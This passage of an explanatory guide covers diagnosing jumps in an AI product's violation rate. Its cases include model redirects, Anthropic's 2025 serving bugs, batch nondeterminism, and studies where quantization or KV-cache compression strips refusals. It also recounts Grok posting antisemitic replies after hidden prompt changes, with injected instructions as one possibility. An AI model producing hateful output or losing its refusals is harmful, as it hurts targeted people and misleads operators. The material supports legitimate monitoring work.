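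| System prompt hash | The exact standing instructions | It misses any text that the provider adds |
| Classifier version | The model, threshold and instructions behind each flag | A classifier behind an API can change as well |
| Server pool and region | The group of machines that answered | A customer usually knows the region at most |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly produce a different hash, so matching hashes show that two files are the same. The operator should compute a system prompt's hash before software inserts the date or the user's name. Otherwise nearly every request will have a different hash, making real edits hard to detect.

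Weight hashes are most useful to labs and to operators that run downloaded models on their own machines. The server should compute the hash when it loads the file, because it may load a different file from the correct one in storage. A signature adds proof of who issued the file. Users of a hosted API have no file to compare a weight hash with, so for them it would be another label to take on trust.

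The classifier also needs to be checked for redirects. Suppose the story-writing app uses gemini-2.5-flash to judge its conversations. Since 1 December 2026, Google has also redirected that name, to gemini-3.5-flash-lite. The app's violation rate could jump that day even if the model that writes the stories had not changed.

### Several models in one conversation

A team should also store these fields once per message rather than once per conversation, and ChatGPT is an example of why.

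In September 2025 subscribers complained that ChatGPT was switching them from GPT-4o to other models without telling them. Early that month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had outlined a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that a test was under way, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. It decided this for each message, and the switch was temporary.

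According to The Decoder, the September plan had presented this routing as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley's description covered emotional topics in general. Users, not Turley, identified "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the model that took over. Turley said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, it was otherwise not particularly clear when a switch had happened, and users could not turn the feature off.

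With routing of this kind, one conversation might leave the following log. The names are invented.

| Message | Requested name | Returned version | System prompt hash | Classifier | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chat | default-0506 | a41f | v7 | No |
| 2 | chat | safety-0410 | a41f | v7 | Yes |
| 3 | chat | default-0506 | a41f | v7 | No |

If the team stored only the version that answered last, it would blame the default model for a violation by the safety model. A classifier that labels whole conversations causes a similar problem because it does not show which message broke the policy. The team then has to run the classifier on individual messages or have someone read the conversation.

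Even with a complete log, comparing the two models' rates can be misleading. Suppose the router sends 10,000 sensitive messages to the safety model and 990,000 ordinary ones to the default model. The safety model breaks the policy in answering 50 of its messages (0.5%) and the default model in answering 99 (0.01%), so the safety model looks 50 times worse. But the default model would have broken the policy on 100 of the sensitive messages, so the safety model halved the violations among them. A fair comparison would give both models the same messages.

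### Joining violations to versions

Now suppose the story-writing app reaches its 0.29% on a day when a new version is answering half of its 200,000 conversations. The team groups the day's 580 flags by the returned version. Here are two possible results:

| Returned version | Conversations | Flags if the new version is responsible | Flags if something else is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100,000 | 190 (0.19%) | 290 (0.29%) |
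| New | 100,000 | 390 (0.39%) | 290 (0.29%) |
| Both | 200,000 | 580 (0.29%) | 580 (0.29%) |

In the first result, the old version still has its usual rate and the new one accounts for the whole increase. The gap of 200 flags is about eight standard deviations if conversations are independent, or a little over three if flags cluster among heavy users as much as in the earlier example. The team can check this result by watching the overall rate, which should climb towards 0.39% if the rollout continues and return to 0.19% if the team rolls the new version back.

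The second result rules out the new version as the main cause. Conversations handled by the old version have become worse by the same amount, so the team should look for something that both versions share, such as the classifier, the system prompt or the users.

The first result can still be misleading if the two versions serve different people. Providers often start a rollout with one country or one group of subscribers, and that group may request more explicit scenes than the rest. The team should repeat the comparison within each segment, a group of conversations that share a feature such as language or product. If the new version is worse among both German free users and Japanese subscribers, a difference in audience is unlikely to explain the result.

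Google's redirect allowed no such comparison within the Gemini API, because it sent every request for the old name to the new model. A customer could only compare the days before with the days after, and anything else that changed on 6 May would have confounded the result. A partial remedy was available while Vertex AI still served the March model. A customer could have sent the same prompts through both services on the same day and scored the answers with the same classifier.

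### When the version string stays the same

The returned version in a log may also be the same before and after the jump. This makes an ordinary redirect unlikely if the field comes from the company that runs the model, but it is less certain with resellers. In *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, a customer suspected Vercel, a hosting company, of answering requests for gemini-3-pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and pointed its name to the newer model. The customer relied on their own benchmarks, which are grounds for suspicion but not proof.

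Even a provider that labels its models honestly can change the serving system, hidden instructions or an output filter without giving the model a new version name. It can also load new weights under the old name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. To detect such changes, an outsider has to compare the model's answers, using statistical tests for whether an endpoint has changed. A provider can also send requests to the wrong servers by mistake, as Anthropic did with some requests to Claude three months after Google's redirect.

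## Faults in the serving system: Claude in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving system made some Claude answers worse. Anthropic reported a loss of quality and no rise in policy violations, but a fault of the same kind could raise a violation rate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains in unusual detail how a model can start to answer differently while its weights stay the same.

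Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. The complaints were justified, though Willison (2025) remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

### The three faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

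| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Misconfigured token generation | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug in top-k selection | About 25 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The most likely token sometimes missing |

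The first fault was in the routing. On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some ordinary short requests to servers that the company was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent many more short requests to these servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers answered short requests badly.

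The second fault came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed to its TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. A small error in a token's score can cause this. In the earlier example with two candidate words, the unwanted word scored 7 lower and appeared about 9 times in 10,000. A fault that added 7 to its score would make it appear half the time.

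The third fault was a compiler bug that affected how the system chose tokens. A model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Most would be nonsense in context, so sampling code discards the unlikely ones before it draws a token. *Top-k selection* keeps the *k* most likely tokens. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, which Anthropic typically sets at 0.99 or 0.999. Both methods require finding the highest-ranked tokens, which is slow when a model runs across tens of chips. Anthropic used a faster, approximate version of top-k. It can make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter, but the compiler bug caused mistakes among the most likely tokens.

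The trouble had started in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, where a model should always choose that token. The cause was mixed precision. Claude computes probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two to three significant digits, but the TPU's processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. To save time, the compiler, which turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to fp32 and left others in bf16.

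If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005, the first ranks higher in fp32. In bf16 both round to about 0.4004, so a step that works in bf16 treats them as tied and may pick the second. When two steps differ in this way over which token ranks first, the most probable token can be excluded entirely.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the precision problem. On 26 August 2025 they deployed new sampling code that fixed the problem, and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had also been hiding a bug that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, and withdrew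 the new code from Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too, and then switched to exact top-k.

A bug of this kind could turn refusals into answers. For example, a model asked for an explicit scene might begin with "I" (as in "I can't write that") 97% of the time, "Sure" 2% of the time and something else 1% of the time. If the sampling code drops "I", the model begins with "Sure" two-thirds of the time.

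### Why the faults took weeks to find

Before deploying a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand and tries the change on a small group of users. None of these checks caught the faults. Anthropic says this was because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

When a model usually scores 80% on a 500-question test, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If faulty servers score only 60% but receive 0.8% of the questions, the average falls by 0.16 points, which is too little to notice amid that random variation. Sending all 500 questions to the faulty servers would lower the score by 20 points. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

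The faults also overlapped and affected platforms differently. The two sampling faults affected only Anthropic's own API. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Customers of the three services could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Claude had become worse.

Individual users were also affected unevenly, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once a faulty server has answered a user, it will probably answer the follow-up messages too. If a router sent 16% of messages to faulty servers at random, 58% of five-message conversations would include at least one answer from a faulty server. With perfectly sticky routing, only 16% of conversations would be affected, but every message in them would go to a faulty server. Over the episode, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message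 go to the wrong type of server.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to a change that looked routine. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and engineers often needed those to reproduce a bug.

Outsiders learned about these faults late. Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours, until the early morning of 28 August. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), which copies the company's status notice, shows that Anthropic posted the notice on the 29th. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) gave the dates of the routing fault, five weeks after it began and five days after the company deployed a fix. That notice described two faults, and the postmortem eight days later described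 three. A customer whose violation rate jumped on 26 August would have found no explanation on the status page that day.

Some engineers thought better software testing would have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. A test that top-k selection always keeps the most likely token would take little compute and be much less noisy than a benchmark. However, it would have caught the bug only if it ran at one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

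### How a bad server disappears in the average

The story-writing app's true violation rate rose from 0.10% to about 0.21% when its dashboard jumped to 0.29%. A fault on a minority of servers could produce the same jump. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall true rate = share on faulty servers × their rate + share on other servers × usual rate

If 16% of conversations reach faulty servers with a true violation rate of 0.79%, and the rest reach servers with a rate of 0.10%, the overall rate is 0.16 × 0.79% + 0.84 × 0.10%, or 0.21%. The dashboard shows only that the average has roughly doubled, although the rate on the faulty servers is nearly eight times the rate on the others.

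If 0.8% of conversations go to the same servers, the overall true rate is 0.106% and the dashboard shows about 0.195% instead of 0.19%. That increase is half a standard deviation, even if we optimistically assume that conversations are independent. The Shewhart chart described earlier would take more than 160 days on average to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM chart would take about 38. Anthropic's routing fault stayed at its initial low level for 24 days, so either chart would probably have missed a fault of this size until the load-balancing change made it much larger.

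Separate rates for each group of servers, or *server pool*, reveal the fault much sooner. These are one day's flags with 0.8% of conversations on the faulty pool:

| Servers | Conversations | Flags on a usual day | Flags with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pool | 1,600 | 3 | 13 |
| All others | 198,400 | 377 | 377 |
| Total | 200,000 | 380 | 390 |

The total has barely moved, but the faulty pool has four times its usual number of flags. If conversations are independent, chance would produce 13 or more flags there on about two days in 100,000. A team that watches a hundred pools would see such a false alarm about once every 500 days. Heavy users make false alarms more common, particularly with sticky routing, which may send every message from a person with 20 flags to the same pool. The team can check whether the excess continues the next day.

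As with a gradual rollout, the team should compare similar requests, such as short requests on the long-context servers and short requests on the ordinary servers, because long conversations might break the policy more often on any server. Comparisons by hardware type and region should also use similar requests.

Sometimes a fault affects only requests with a particular feature. *Incident History*, a copy of Claude's status page, records a fault that lasted nearly ten hours on 22 and 23 April 2026 and lowered the quality of some structured outputs, which are answers that must follow a format set by the customer. Requests without structured outputs were unaffected. An operator that used structured outputs in only one product could have seen the fault only in that product.

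OpenAI used this approach in October 2025, after users complained that its coding agent Codex had become worse. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), the company changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. This also eased the privacy problem, because users chose to send those conversations. Engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware and trained models to predict from the hardware, server cluster, software version and other details whether users would keep using Codex. Both methods suggested that some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it.

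The investigators also found a sampling bug that made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They found no single large fault that explained the complaints. The retention analysis is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI did not publish the size of the hardware effect, and people stop using a product for many reasons. The evaluations on each type of hardware are more convincing because OpenAI controlled the questions.

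A team comparing violation rates has an advantage over Anthropic's engineers, who needed to see what was wrong with the answers. The classifier has already labelled every conversation, so the team can count flags by server pool without reading the conversations. A customer cannot see the pools, but one that used Sonnet 4 through both Anthropic's API and Vertex AI could have compared the two services on the same day. Log probabilities may also reveal a change in hardware or serving software. Chauvin and colleagues designed their test to detect such changes, but it does not distinguish them from new weights.

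### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparisons between servers are noisy partly because a healthy server can give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

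A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how it divides long sums. Batches tend to grow when more people use the service, which changes the order of the additions and slightly shifts each token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one scores higher, and all the text after that token may change.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

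Providers rarely use batch-invariant routines because they are slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with them. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a reproducible answer, the server's output fell by 56%, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower routines too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that these routines also don't make different types of GPU produce the same results.

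Batch effects can change whether a model refuses a prompt, but they seldom do. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports an experiment that sent the same prompts to small models in batches of different sizes. Automatic scoring found a changed safety label in 0.51% of cases. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and accepted only 17, mostly because the others were the same refusal in different words, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again with the standard routines and none changed with batch-invariant ones. In a larger comparison of 15 models, 159 changes went from an answer to a refusal and 81 went from a refusal to an answer. If that pattern held in a real product, larger batches would slightly lower its violation rate.

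Testers can also miss these effects. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) measured a small model whose scores did not depend on batch size when inputs were 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, more than half of the measurements changed in batches of 8 or 16. A team that sends test prompts of only one length could therefore wrongly conclude that its server always gives the same answer.

### Whether cheaper serving weakens refusals

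Quantization is a more plausible cause of a large jump. A provider can quantize a model's weights or its *KV cache*, the stored results from earlier tokens that the model uses to write the next one. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so compressing it saves money.

Engineers usually check a quantized model for accuracy and *perplexity*, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text. Neither measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods of storing weights in 4 bits. Q4_K_M,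 another format of roughly 4 bits, never changed the refusal rate by more than 3 points.

The number of bits is a poor guide to how a model's safety behaviour will change. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that one 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training) 10.3 percentage points less often than the original. Kadadekar had found that the AWQ version of the same model refused harmful requests 22.7 percentage points less often. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but their results make it hard to believe that 4-bit storage consistently makes even this one model safer or less safe.

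Kaya proposes that the pattern of rounding errors matters more than their size. To test this, Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights, which kept their size but destroyed their pattern. The average effect on refusals was then close to zero. Halving the unshuffled errors left a smaller shift of 5.8 points in the same direction.

Compressing the cache can do as much damage. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) found that a 4-bit cache turned 15.2% of Mistral 7B's refusals into compliance while raising its perplexity by only 3%. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, a Qwen model lost 7.1% of its refusals with an 8-bit cache in one number format and 30.3% in a coarser one. Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all of its refusals with a 3-bit cache but lost 91.8% of them with a 2-bit one.

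To apply these percentages to the story-writing app, suppose its model refuses 1,000 requests for explicit scenes each day and breaks the policy in another 200 conversations. The jump to 0.29% requires about 220 more violations a day.

| Change in serving | Refusals lost | Extra violations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Different batch size, if every change went from refusal to compliance | 0.16% | 2 |
| 8-bit cache, finer format | 7.1% | 71 |
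| 4-bit cache, as with Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 152 |
| 8-bit cache, coarser format | 30.3% | 303 |

A different batch size could not explain the jump, but a compressed cache could explain all of it. The comparison is rough because the researchers used blunt requests for harmful material, and a model may respond quite differently to a request for a love scene.

The most alarming results also come from small models. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, but a Qwen model with 72 billion weights lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits. Size alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its refusals, and Kaya concludes that each quantized version has to be compared with its original.

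*Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), which presents a new way to compress the cache, does not make that comparison. The researchers measured perplexity and accuracy but, as they acknowledge, not refusals. A provider that adopted the method because of those results would need to test refusals itself, using more than a handful of prompts. When Kaya moved three models from 16 bits to 8, the judge's label changed for between 3% and 10% of prompts, but the changes largely cancelled out and the overall rate of harmful answers did not shift significantly.

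## Changed instructions around an unchanged model: Grok in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

A model with the same weights, running on healthy servers, can still start to misbehave if someone changes the instructions around it. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X. xAI blamed a few lines of old instructions. In March and April 2026, changes to settings, software and instructions made Anthropic's Claude Code worse at programming, again without new weights. The Claude Code case involved quality rather than policy violations, but Anthropic published much more than xAI did about how it found the causes.

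### Sixteen hours on X

When X users tag @grok in a post, Grok replies publicly. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI updated Grok that weekend with an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI published this instruction.

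They could not see the next change, which xAI made at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The company updated the code that prepares a request before the model receives it. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update added a set of "deprecated", or obsolete, instructions. The 11 instructions covered matters from humour to the use of links.

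By Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In one thread it accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and hinted that her supposed surname, Steinberg, explained why. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with such people, it named Hitler.

xAI says it noticed the replies that morning and began to investigate. Outsiders were already looking for a cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, an article published just before 8 AM Pacific, quotes Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who traced Grok's shift to the right to the published prompt. By then the unpublished instructions had been live for nearly nine hours.

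*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that at around 3 PM Grok attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration". That explanation contradicts xAI's later statement that the fault was independent of the model. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, because the chatbot usually has no information about how its maker has deployed it.

xAI disabled the bot on X at 3:13 PM, a little over 16 hours after the update. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, notes that people could still talk to Grok in a private tab, and that xAI turned the public account back on when it published its explanation on 12 July.

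### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible instructions. Ablation means removing part of a system to see what changes. xAI blamed three of the 11 instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

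xAI says these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage the user. They also made it reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. This could feed on itself, since each hateful reply becomes part of the thread that the next reply has to match.

If this explanation is right, violations should have been far more common in threads that already contained hateful posts. xAI could have checked this in its logs, but it published no violation rates for Grok with or without the three lines.

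### What the critics disputed

The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified". *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) quotes his objection that in one widely shared thread, Grok introduced the antisemitism without any earlier bigoted post and continued while several users pushed back. Engadget also reports that Grok made unprompted Nazi references.

This is a good objection to the idea that Grok merely echoed extremists, but a weaker one to the ablation result, because an instruction to be unafraid of giving offence could have an effect even in a polite thread. Screenshots are also incomplete evidence. In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi warns that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous may not have been. Neo-Nazi accounts were goading the bot that day, as NPR reports.

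The timing is a bigger problem for xAI. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* (Swindle) describes a weekend conversation in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominate the major film studios and that critics link this to "subversive" themes. Fast Company (2025) dates the start of that exchange to Saturday, so an update made late on Monday cannot explain it. *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Criticised for Antisemitism Rhetoric and Disability Slur* (Jackson, 2025) reports that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic. Something had therefore probably changed before the 11 instructions returned.

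Others doubted that instructions alone could have such an effect. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, objected that small prompt changes do not push other companies' models into Nazism. Before xAI had explained the incident, Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget that he thought a change in training was more likely (*How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*). Musk partly agreed, writing in a 12 July post that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (reproduced in Maginative, 2025).

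These views are compatible with xAI's explanation. Poorly trained weights may have made Grok capable of such posts for months, and the restored instructions may have triggered them. An ablation can identify the trigger, but it can't show that a better-trained model would have reacted the same way to the same instructions.

The best public evidence that new weights were not the trigger is that Grok's private tab reportedly behaved normally while the public bot did not. Kagi, a search company that offers Grok through xAI's API, also told its users that the bot on X was separate from the model Kagi received. The recovery is less informative because several things changed at about the same time, as they did when OpenAI repaired GPT-4o. xAI deleted the instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and, on 9 July, introduced a new model, Grok 4.

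The old instructions probably set off the worst posts of 8 July, but they do not explain all of the change in Grok's behaviour that week.

### Why outsiders blamed the wrong lines

xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an earlier incident. On 10 July, Willison guessed that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were the root of the problem. He corrected himself two days later. As Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out, the line about not being afraid to offend had never appeared in the published history. xAI updated that history by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

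The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a better way to study a prompt from outside. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API and added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, so they could vary the instructions without relying on old screenshots. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes, so even instructions written with a clear purpose can have the opposite effect on some topics.

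Outsiders can use this method only on prompts they have. The published prompt of 8 July lacks the lines that xAI blamed, so replaying it would not test them.

xAI blamed people for two earlier incidents. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer attributed the instruction to an employee who had not absorbed the company's culture. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), that someone had got around its review process. State of Digital Publishing says independent researchers got similar answers by placing an instruction about white genocide before their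 questions. This makes a prompt change a very plausible cause but doesn't show who made it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Complaints about Claude Code were vaguer. In March 2026, users said it seemed forgetful, repetitive or less intelligent. Anthropic again struggled at first to distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

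| Active in 2026 | Change | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster but somewhat weaker answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one coding-quality evaluation |

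Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it answers. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in an in-product message. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly weaker results with much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

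The bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but the cache expires when a session is idle. If a user returned after more than an hour, the program would have to process the conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to discard old reasoning once at that point. The bug made the program discard all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was partway through a task, Claude could lose its reasoning about that task too. These requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

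Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. It added these length limits because the new Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy.

The changes overlapped, as Anthropic's server faults had in 2025. From 26 March to 7 April, someone who resumed an old session at the default setting had both weaker reasoning and missing reasoning. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes should have affected a user with the latest version, so problems in that week would point to an outdated program or another cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions a possible cause that Anthropic did not address. Users said that Claude Code handed subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

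### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but often not the version that customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug difficult to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test lasting a few minutes could not trigger it. The bug passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

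Several weeks of testing had found no measurable loss from the length limits. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only after it removed lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. The earlier tests may not have included the kind of task that suffered, and may also have been too small. On the 500-question test described earlier, where a model usually scores 80%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, so a 3-point drop would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

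A team that runs enough evaluations will also find a drop somewhere by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed similar results, but Anthropic did not publish the number of questions or runs. Anthropic says the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing them alone could have understated the harm.

InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the limits. The user wrote a script to counteract the instructions and said the output improved. InfoQ is too generous in treating this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, because the script addressed five failings at once and nobody ran a controlled comparison.

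Stella Laurenzo's independent audit was more systematic. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to editing sooner. Customers with logs like these can show that behaviour has changed without access to Anthropic's internal information, but they may not be able to tell which of several overlapping changes was responsible.

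### How to run an ablation

Suppose the story-writing app's violation rate jumps after its team edits the system prompt. The easiest test is to run the same stored requests with the full old prompt and with the new one, keeping the model snapshot, temperature, reasoning effort and classifier fixed. If the old prompt produces just as many violations, the edit did not cause the jump, and the team doesn't need to study it line by line.

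If the old prompt does better, the team can test the new lines separately and together. Here is an invented result for borderline requests, where the edit added two lines:

| New lines in the prompt | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| "Stay in character" only | 3% |
| "Match the user's tone" only | 4% |
| Both | 15% |

Added alone, each line looks nearly harmless. If their effects simply added up, both together would give 5%. The other 10 points come from the *interaction* between them:

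interaction = rate with both − rate with first only − rate with second only + rate with neither

Removing lines one at a time from the new prompt would expose this problem, since taking out either line cuts the rate to 4% or less. But if either of two lines alone produces a 15% rate, removing one changes nothing, and the team may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. For this reason, it is worth also adding lines one at a time to the old prompt.

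Testing every combination of instructions soon becomes impractical, since Grok's 11 restored instructions allow 2,048 combinations. If a single line is responsible, a team can find it in about four rounds by removing half of the candidate lines, checking whether the violations stop, and halving the remaining candidates again. This search can fail if the violations depend on lines that interact and those lines end up in different halves.

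The number of answers needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly this many independent answers for each prompt:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

Distinguishing a rate of 15% from 4% takes about 110 answers per prompt. Distinguishing the app's usual true rate of 0.10% from 0.21% in ordinary traffic takes about 20,000, even with perfect labels, so testing with requests that often trigger the fault requires far fewer answers. For a quality test, distinguishing 80% from 77% takes about 2,900. Using more questions works better than repeating the same few, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

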